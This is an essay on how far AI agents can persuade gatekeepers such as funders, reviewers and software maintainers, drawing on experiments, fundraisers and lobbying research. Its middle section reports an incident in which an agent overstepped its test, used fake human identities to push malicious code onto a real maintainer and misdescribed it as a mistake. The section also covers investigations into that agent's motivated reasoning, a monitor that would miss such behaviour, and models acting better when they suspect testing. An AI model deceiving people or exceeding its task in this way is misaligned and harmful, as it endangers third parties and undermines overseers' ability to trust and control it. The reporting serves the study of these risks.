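However, an official's decision usually depends on a threshold, which a 0 to 100 scale doesn't show. If a reviewer must be 80% confident before approving a request, an argument that raises her confidence from 40% to 54% won't change her decision. The same 14-point increase would be enough for a reviewer who started at 70%. Average shifts in opinion therefore can't show how many refusals would become approvals. A strict burden of proof on the applicant should reduce that number.

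Grant reviewers make decisions of this kind with real money. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined confidential research proposals from two American universities and estimated from the wording of each abstract how much of it a language model had written or revised. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low involvement, holding each investigator's usual success constant. The researchers found no clear difference at the National Science Foundation.

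They stress that this is a correlation. Investigators may have used AI more on proposals that were already promising or closer to what the agency usually funds. Proposals with more AI involvement did resemble recently funded work more closely. Human applicants also chose what to ask for, so the study covers AI only as a writing aid. The possible advantage is also modest and appeared at only one of the two agencies.

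Experts can also follow bad advice that comes with no argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong, and inexperienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The results suggest that expertise gives only partial protection, though they don't predict error rates in hospitals because the researchers made up the suggestions. An agent with a record of sound small requests could benefit from the same trust when it makes a large one.

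Asking an AI to justify its work may not help a reviewer. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a language model to analyse a business problem. When they challenged its analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it also gave them large amounts of data they had not requested. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of having a person check an AI's work. That claim is too broad for a study of one kind of task and one model, GPT-4, from 2023. But the study shows why a reviewer should check an AI's work against another source as well as questioning the AI.

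### Does it help to know that the persuader is an AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Knowing that they were talking to an AI might not make officials more careful. In Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that a person had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, and changed their minds more. The study used everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and an official who has to write down her objections might behave differently.

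Warning people about the AI's purpose has had mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, plainly telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not make it detectably less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a fuller warning did help. It explained that models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side of an issue, and one version also stated which answer the AI had been instructed to promote. The added detail may explain the difference, since it gives readers something specific to look for.

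### Adding an opposing advocate

A gatekeeper could also have a second AI argue against the first. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual claims about COVID-19. People judged whether a claim was true, then either followed a debate between two AIs or questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

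The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against people who were already right. Only 49.3% of them still gave the right answer afterwards. A manager who correctly doubts an agent's request and hears only from that agent is in much the same position.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote did better still, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both studies support using an opposing advocate, and this one also supports asking more than one person.

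The gains are limited, since people still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time after Carro's debates. The two debaters were also copies of the same model, so neither had better access to the facts. An applicant's agent may have internal records that the opposing AI lacks, which would make the debate as lopsided as the FAA's discussions with Boeing. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is even riskier, because debate lowered the accuracy of some models that Carro and colleagues tested.

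In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a language model against human experts in formal debates and found that it argued well even when its opponents could reply. This suggests that having a human argue the other side may not be enough to counter AI persuasion.

### Will larger models persuade much better?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, estimated that a tenfold increase in a model's scale added about 1.6 pp to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add just over 3 pp. Further training, after a model has learned from large amounts of text, can matter more. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that such training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their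 instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. A small model with the right training could therefore be a strong persuader.

Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best in the 2026 experiments. Earlier evidence on differences between models is thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no model family clearly ahead, but it had too few comparisons to rule out real differences.

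If AI's lead comes mainly from the volume of information it provides, the lead should eventually level off in short chats, because people can read only so much. An agent that deals with the same official for months would face a looser limit. It could learn which evidence she trusts and build a track record with her. A 14-minute conversation with a stranger can't test either of these advantages.

### Who would gain

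Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could concentrate influence in two ways. Large companies, political campaigns and governments could buy the best systems and use them instead of professional persuaders. Even if everyone had the same access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is a benign example of that power.

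Like Nay, the researchers think cheap AI could help charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals. People might also become better informed if the AI's claims are more accurate than the advocacy they replace and people can understand them.

Cheap AI persuasion would probably help weaker parties most in disputes where they now make no case at all. A residents' group that cannot pay a lobbyist would gain little if a developer bought the same AI and sent twice as many arguments, but the planning official would at least hear a competent case from both sides. People in Rahman's and Carro's experiments judged better when they heard both sides argued competently.

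## AI agents that asked people for money

In the donation experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for money from people the researchers had recruited and given £1 each. An AI agent raising money outside a laboratory has to find people who will listen and persuade them to give their own money. A chatbot called Truth Terminal got $50,000 from one investor in 2024. Teams of agents in the AI Village project raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026.

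### Truth Terminal and the $50,000 grant

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, made Truth Terminal by training a freely available Llama model on his own conversations with Claude. In mid-2024 he gave it an account on X, where it posted crude jokes and musings about its own existence. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found the account when it had a few dozen followers. According to The Information, he followed the bot, then began to chat and joke with it and flatter it.

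International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* recounts the public negotiation that followed in July. The bot posted that it refused to be bought. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed. It listed "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case it lost the ability to earn. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

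Applicants normally have to find a funder, persuade the funder to consider them and work out what kind of support to ask for. Here the funder took care of all three steps, and the bot only had to say how much money it wanted.

### Who approved the posts and held the wallet

Ayrey said that the bot wrote its own posts but that he filtered them for "isms and infohazards" (bigotry, and ideas that could harm readers). In an interview with Zarinah Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he also described choosing among several continuations that the model produced. He told followers that he never put messages into its prompts, which may well be true. But he had screened the posts that Andreessen answered, and picking the best of several drafts improves the result even if the editor writes none of it. Max Weiss made a similar selection when he discarded about half of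 the GPT-2 comments he read.

Ayrey controlled the money too. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that in October 2024 he said he held the bot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. The following January he set up a foundation with human custodians, which avoids the question of whether an AI can own property. Even having its own wallet would not have made the bot independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent make payments without a human approving each one, but whoever runs the agent can still shut it down. Truth Terminal probably couldn't even make payments without approval, because it could only write posts.

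The bot asked for the money, but its maker, Ayrey, received it and decided how to spend it. He was therefore the principal, in the sense used for the cloud budget.

### Where the millions came from

Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire, but Andreessen's bitcoin contributed little to that. The bot had been posting about a joke religion based on an obscene picture from the early internet. In October 2024 an anonymous user of a coin-making website turned the joke into a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value depends largely on hype. The user called it Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and the bot endorsed it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the coin's total value passed $500 million in just over a week.

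Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) say in *Truth Terminal* that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token and eventually led to GOAT. But the bot had posted about launching a token before the money arrived, and neither it nor Ayrey created GOAT. Andreessen's posts probably mattered more than his bitcoin, because they brought the bot an audience.

Truth Terminal's fortune consisted mostly of gifts from speculators. Many sent their own coins to promote them, since anyone who looked up the famous wallet would see them. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard and counts more than 300 kinds of token in it, most with no real value. The headline figures for GOAT are also misleading. The blog Am I Stronger Yet? gives the example of someone who issues 150 million coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar. The coins are then worth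 $150 million on paper, but nobody would pay that for them.

The traders seem to have cared a lot about whether an AI was really writing the posts. On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups", and some of them concluded that a human must be typing. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to 21 cents, before recovering to 39 cents. Meme coin prices swing sharply for many reasons, so the typo may not explain the whole fall. Ayrey said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X.

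The bot's endorsements were now valuable, so it had become a kind of gatekeeper, but it was a poor one. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto promoters.

### Persuasion, patronage or entertainment?

Andreessen said on his podcast that he found the project "hilarious", according to the newsletter Brainworms USA. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men were playing up a good story for their followers. Protos cannot know what Andreessen was thinking, but a venture capitalist is unlikely to have thought that a chatbot with 40 followers had no owner.

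The grant is best described as patronage. Andreessen paid for an artist's work because it amused him, and the sum was small for a man of his wealth. The bot's request mattered because it was part of the joke. If Ayrey had submitted the same budget under his own name, it would have been an ordinary application for arts funding, and Andreessen might never have read it. But nothing in the exchange suggests that the bot changed Andreessen's mind about anything, and the same posts would probably have earned nothing from a funder who had to justify the payment to a committee.

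The bot is more likely to have persuaded Ayrey. Early on, the model told him it felt a sting in its heart at the thought that he would probably delete it. He later gave it access to its old conversations, the means to make images, other AIs to talk to and the account on X. He told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". In a podcast interview, though, he said he had decided to "play the role of the gullible AI researcher", which sounds more like acting than being persuaded. He also stood to gain financially if people believed the story of a bot that got its own way. In October 2024 he disclosed that he held GOAT worth $490,000, though he said he had not traded any.

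### The 2025 charity fundraiser

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first run of the AI Village, in which four agents were asked to raise money for a charity of their choice while the public watched. Each agent had its own computer, and all four shared a chat room with human visitors. They ran for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or about $33 for each hour the team was running.

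Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page, posted on Twitter, sent a press release, answered questions from the public and wrote to the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are unusually interested in charities of this kind. The organisers replaced the other three agents with newer models during the project. They asked one of these, GPT-4.1, to go to sleep because it hindered the others so much.

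Humans helped in other ways too. The organisers had to urge the agents to stop writing progress trackers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email, it invented an address, and a person had to explain why the message would not arrive. But visitors also wasted the agents' time by asking for games, cat videos and maths lessons in Spanish.

Some websites stopped the agents before they could ask anyone for anything. Being persuasive doesn't help an agent get past a rule against bots unless it is willing to lie about what it is. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot while the model was trying to build up enough standing to post in the relevant forums. The Claude models refused to tick a box declaring that they were not robots.

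### The 2026 fundraiser

The organisers repeated the exercise with newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

She mainly blames a lack of human interest. In 2025 most of the money came from people who were following the agents' progress. In 2026 the chat room was closed to humans, so visitors could no longer encourage or help the agents. People had also grown used to AI agents at work, and a fundraiser run by them was less of a curiosity.

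The agents' own choices probably contributed. After a week of interacting with other agents online, they aimed most of their promotion at AIs, which were unlikely to donate. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before. A competent human fundraiser would have noticed within a day that no potential donors were reading. The loss of novelty does not explain why the agents kept writing to each other.

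The two totals cannot show whether newer models are better or worse at raising money. The chat room, the agents' recent experience and the public's interest in them changed along with the models, and any of these changes could have affected the totals. Each fundraiser also happened only once, and two or three generous donors could account for the $1,474 gap between them. A fair test would run old and new models in the same month, under the same rules, and repeat the comparison several times. Even that test could not recreate the conditions of 2025 because, as Tekofsky notes, the first fundraiser run by AI agents had already taken place.

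### A game between language models

Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, had eight language models play 280 simulated games in which one model tried to persuade another to give up $100. The persuader played a friendly salesperson or fundraiser. The other model played a savvy consumer who had just won the money in a lottery and wanted to keep it. Each had up to ten turns, and a third model decided how much the consumer had handed over.

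Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that defence has the advantage, because every model earned a higher rating for resisting than for persuading. Their scoring makes this result easy to get, because all the ratings start level and defenders as a group end up rated higher whenever they keep more than half of the money. Defenders kept all of it in only 80 of the 280 games, and lost about $20 on average. Results varied greatly by model. GPT-5.2 gave away nothing in 66% of its games as the defender, compared with 6% for Mixtral, an older model.

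Consumers who asked for proof tended to keep more of their money, and those who flatly refused slightly less. That fits the advice to check an applicant's claims, but the models may have turned to flat refusals in games that were already going badly. The fundraisers also invented names, organisations and stories of hardship, although nobody had told them to deceive. The game gave them no real charity to describe, so they had few true things to say, and a model raising money for a real cause might invent less.

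We can't learn much about people from these results. The consumer was a model with an imaginary $100, so giving the money away only worsened its score, and it was cautious because it had been told to be savvy. It also had to answer every message until the money or the turns ran out, whereas a person could stop replying.

### What the laboratory provided

In both the canvasser experiment and the simulation, the persuader asked for money for a charitable purpose, and the listener would keep replying and had new money to spend. Sakhawat and Sadab chose a lottery win because people tend to part with a windfall more easily than with their savings.

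The AI Village's agents had only one of these advantages, a trusted cause, because they were raising money for established charities. They had to compete for attention with everything else on the internet, and donors gave their own money. In 2025 the live stream partly made up for this by drawing an audience that enjoyed watching. Truth Terminal had no trusted cause and was asking for money for its own upkeep, but it had an attentive listener who could give up $50,000 about as easily as the experiment's participants could give up £1.

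These fundraisers are therefore a poor guide to what an agent could get from its own employer. Its manager has to read its requests anyway, it wants to pay for the firm's own work, and the firm has already budgeted for computing. The agent starts with most of what the researchers had to supply, and it does not need to be funny or new.

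## An AI agent and a software maintainer: the July 2026 incident

The Claude models in the AI Village refused to tick a box declaring that they were not robots. In July 2026, an agent running a newer Claude model, Mythos 5, pretended to be several people while trying to get harmful code into a piece of public software, which required the maintainer's approval.

### What a maintainer guards

Anyone may read, copy and adapt open-source code or propose a change to it, but only a maintainer can add that change to the official version. The maintainer's approval is valuable to an attacker because the new code will run on the computers of everyone who installs the next version, including companies that know nothing about the project. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software to reach the people who install it.

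In some ways maintainers are in a stronger position than Kelsey was at the FDA. The burden of proof is on the contributor, changes aren't approved automatically after a deadline, and a maintainer can refuse a change for any reason. But many maintainers are unpaid volunteers who review strangers' code in their spare time, and often nobody else has to approve a change before users receive it. A maintainer who refused all outside help would have to do all the work alone.

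### Four days in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it had seven models try to break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 attempts. In ten of them, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts and went beyond the test in nine, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent between 25 and 28 July.

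The agent in the most serious run first tried permitted methods and failed. It then wrongly concluded that it could get into the test network by changing a public software project, whose developers had no connection with the test. It researched the developers, proposed a change containing harmful code and wrote to them as if it were a human user.

After an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its proposal to look harmless and argued with him. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called the problem an honest mistake while trying to put the harmful code back. A second invented user then vouched for the change, but the maintainer still refused it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the agent was still pressing the developers when it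 used up its text allowance and the run ended. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so it gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything to reach the public internet. Some runs also had faulty instructions that put the intended route off limits. Anthropic said this made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI says it had not been clear that models trained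 to behave well needed to be told.

AISI, the agent's principal, wanted the data retrieved but did not want a stranger deceived. The case therefore resembles that of the agent that exaggerates a backlog to finish its analysis by eight. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent wanted access to the software for its own purposes.

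Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*. Her point explains why the agent attacked something, but less well why it attacked people outside the network it had been given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds it more worrying that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes, because those developers have very large financial reasons to prevent it.

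### Who stopped it

The outsider was a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal on security grounds.

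The agent's false witness therefore had some effect even on someone who was right and knew enough to check. The student stopped arguing and tested the code, and the result didn't depend on how many people supported the change or how well they wrote.

According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the malicious code. In Anthropic's account, the outsider examined the agent's code and warned the maintainers first. The two accounts are compatible, but it would be useful to know whether the maintainer would have refused the code without the warning, or whether the outcome depended on an outsider who had no duty to examine it.

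AISI judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since the 25th. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. By October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

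### The claim that the people were simulated

In its written reasoning, the agent often described the people it was deceiving as simulated characters in the test. If it had good reason for this, the incident would be a misunderstanding about where the test ended. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both published their findings on 23 October.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's investigation. The investigators took the agent's summary of its work from just before it proposed the harmful change, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model what it thought about the situation.

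When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour did not change. Even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers identified 15 kinds of reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated and judged all of them invalid. For example, Mythos 5 noted in 83% of its answers that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. In about half, it treated an invitation to contribute as bait. Sometimes it reasoned that a proper test would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the test. That argument is circular because it assumes that the test required the attack. In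 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June of that year.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusion that would let it finish the task acceptably. They note that none of the invalid reasons supported the view that the maintainer was real. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a model that said so had good reasons available. More convincingly, Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they couldn't test this without access to the training data.

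Anthropic also replayed the run without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up.

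These results fit AISI's, since AISI made its additions when the agent was already about to act. They are discouraging for gatekeepers, because a maintainer first hears from such an agent after it has chosen its plan, and by then telling it that she is a real person is unlikely to stop it. The agent's explanations may not help her, or anyone else who reads them, either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

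Both investigations relied heavily on what models wrote about themselves, and both covered only cybersecurity challenges. An agent that prepares accounts has not been told to attack anything, so these percentages can't be applied to its requests for a larger budget.

### Other models

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge and tested whether it would attack someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and what its reasoning mainly mentioned when it didn't.

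| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
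| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because a length limit cut most of its runs short.

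Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both investigations. In Anthropic's replays, they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to this improvement, while AISI says it cannot tell, because the newer models more often reasoned that someone might be testing them. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

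AISI is right to be cautious. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with a maintainer it believes is real, and neither investigation can distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found, by contrast, that Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its attack rate is a poor guide to what it would do to real people. The attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

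### XZ Utils: a maintainer who was won over

Two years before the AISI incident, a patient attacker succeeded where the agent failed. XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for many years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following spring, unfamiliar users complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and urged Collin to let someone else help run it. Investigators later suspected that these users, like Jia Tan, were invented. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

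Jia Tan gradually became a second maintainer, with the right to add code and publish new versions. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a hidden back door that could have given its owner control of a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his discovery on 29 March, before the affected versions had reached most Linux users.

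Both attackers used invented supporters to pressure a maintainer, but Jia Tan had much more time. The agent put harmful code in its first proposal, so the maintainer had no record of good work to weigh against the warning. Jia Tan had contributed sound work for about two years, so Collin's trust was reasonable given the evidence he had. Collin was in a similar position to the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began.

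Workload also mattered. The agent offered a change that nobody had asked for, and the maintainer lost little by refusing it. Collin had more work than he could manage, and Jia Tan did some of it. Because the help was real, it was more persuasive than any argument for trusting a stranger. It also led to an extreme form of delegated review, in which Jia Tan ended up approving their own code.

Collin was also more isolated. The invented users on his mailing list met little resistance, so their views could pass for those of the project's real users. In 2026 a real reviewer, who had tested the code, opposed the agent's invented one. Freund was an outsider too, but he found the back door only after the harmful versions had been published.

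An AI agent could do much of what Jia Tan did. Models already write good code, and one operator could have agents help hundreds of small projects at once for far less than two years of a skilled programmer's time would cost. Its allowance and the length of the test limited the July agent, but AISI found that one agent had left messages and accounts online that later agents discovered and used, so a campaign could continue after a single run ends. An agent would find it harder to sustain a long campaign against its operator's wishes, because the operator would have months to notice it, but an operator who wanted the attack to succeed would have no reason to stop it.

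In XZ Utils, an overworked maintainer took the obvious step of sharing the job, and the person who joined was the attacker. A second maintainer protects a project better if each must approve the other's changes, and if the first can check who the second is by some means other than the quality of their work.

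## What lobbyists offer, and how much of it an AI agent could supply

Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils largely by doing useful work for two years, while invented users made the arguments. Professional lobbyists also offer officials much more than arguments. If their influence comes mainly from what else they offer, an AI agent that argues brilliantly may still gain very little.

### Who gets a meeting

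A lobbyist has to reach an official before any argument can work. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether money helps. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation, wanted members of the House of Representatives to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. It emailed 191 offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "active political donors", and those to the other 127 called them "concerned constituents".

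Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors (12.5%) arranged a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 that did not (2.4%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Offices that heard about donors were not clearly more likely to grant a meeting of any kind (48.4% against 43.3%), so the wording mainly affected the seniority of the person the visitors met.

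The emails did not say that anyone had given money to the representative being contacted. Offices may have hoped for a future donation, or taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared strongly about the bill. The experiment can't show whether the better meetings achieved anything. Only nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups.

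### Contacts and expertise

Many American lobbyists used to work for the politicians they now lobby. They often say clients pay for their knowledge of policy, while critics say clients pay for their contacts. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by looking at what happened to former Senate aides when their old senator left office. The senator's departure removes most of the contact's value but doesn't change what the aide knows about policy.

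Lobbyists who had been Senate aides brought in 24% less revenue on average after their senator left office. Conversable Economist (2012) quotes the researchers' estimate that this cost a typical lobbyist about $182,000 a year. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for those who had worked for more senior senators. In *The Power of K Street*, the same researchers consider whether weaker aides might simply have worked for senators whose careers were already failing, but in that case revenue would have declined gradually before the senator left.

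The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator they had worked for left office. Some of that presumably came from expertise and some from other contacts. A former aide also knows how the senator thinks, but that knowledge loses its value the day the senator leaves. An AI agent could learn some of it from speeches and votes, but not what the senator says in private.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) estimates how much clients pay for lobbyists' connections and expertise, using disclosure records covering about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It counts lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 8% to 10% more when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more when it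 included a relevant specialist. Lobbyists also tended to follow their contacts to new issues. For example, when a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to take up defence work, where their knowledge of health policy was of little use.

Politicians did seem to value expertise. They mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but were more willing to cross party lines for a specialist. But price premiums measure how scarce something is rather than how useful it is, and expertise was apparently easy to find. When an issue became busy, non-specialists moved into it and the specialists' revenue did not rise. Contacts were harder to acquire. The median campaign donation was only $500, which almost any lobbyist could afford, so Bertrand and colleagues think donations are a sign of relationships built over years. If AI makes expertise cheaper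 still, contacts should account for even more of what clients pay for.

### Free help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, add that donations look too small to buy anything. They cite research finding that farm groups increased their donations by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill. Many think tanks and campaign groups get meetings even though they have no donations to offer and few voters supporting them.

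Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as free labour. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can provide analysis, draft speeches and estimate how other legislators will vote. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2009 news report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements made by more than a dozen members of Congress.

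The help achieves more if the legislator has to work on the issue to receive it. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on the lobbyist's issue. If the lobbyist simply saves the office ten hours, and the office divides them in the usual proportions, the issue gains only two. If the lobbyist instead adds $m$ hours of help for each of the $h$ hours that the office spends on the issue, then

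$$\text{total work on the issue} = h(1+m)$$

With $h = 20$ and $m = 0.5$, the lobbyist's ten hours raise the total from 20 to 30. The office may also spend more of its own time on the issue because each hour now achieves more.

Hall and Deardorff built this theory to explain known patterns, and they accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds. The theory is about elected politicians, who can take sides openly. Regulators are supposed to be neutral, but Biogen's year of joint analysis with the FDA looks similar because the company worked with officials who already hoped the drug would succeed.

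Lobbying still involves argument. Donors use their meetings to make a case, and legislators who receive free analysis will use it to persuade colleagues. But the research suggests that even a good argument seldom persuades someone who disagrees and didn't ask to hear it.

### What an agent has and what it could borrow

Lobbyists and their clients can offer a gatekeeper information, labour, contacts, money, votes and the prospect of a job. An AI agent can supply the first two itself but would have to rely on its principal for most of the rest.

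| What lobbyists offer | What an agent has | What a principal could lend | What the agent still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Public records and fast analysis | Internal data | What officials say in private |
| Labour | Plenty, at low cost | More compute | Authority to sign for the work |
| Contacts | None at first | Introductions and a familiar name | Years of shared history |
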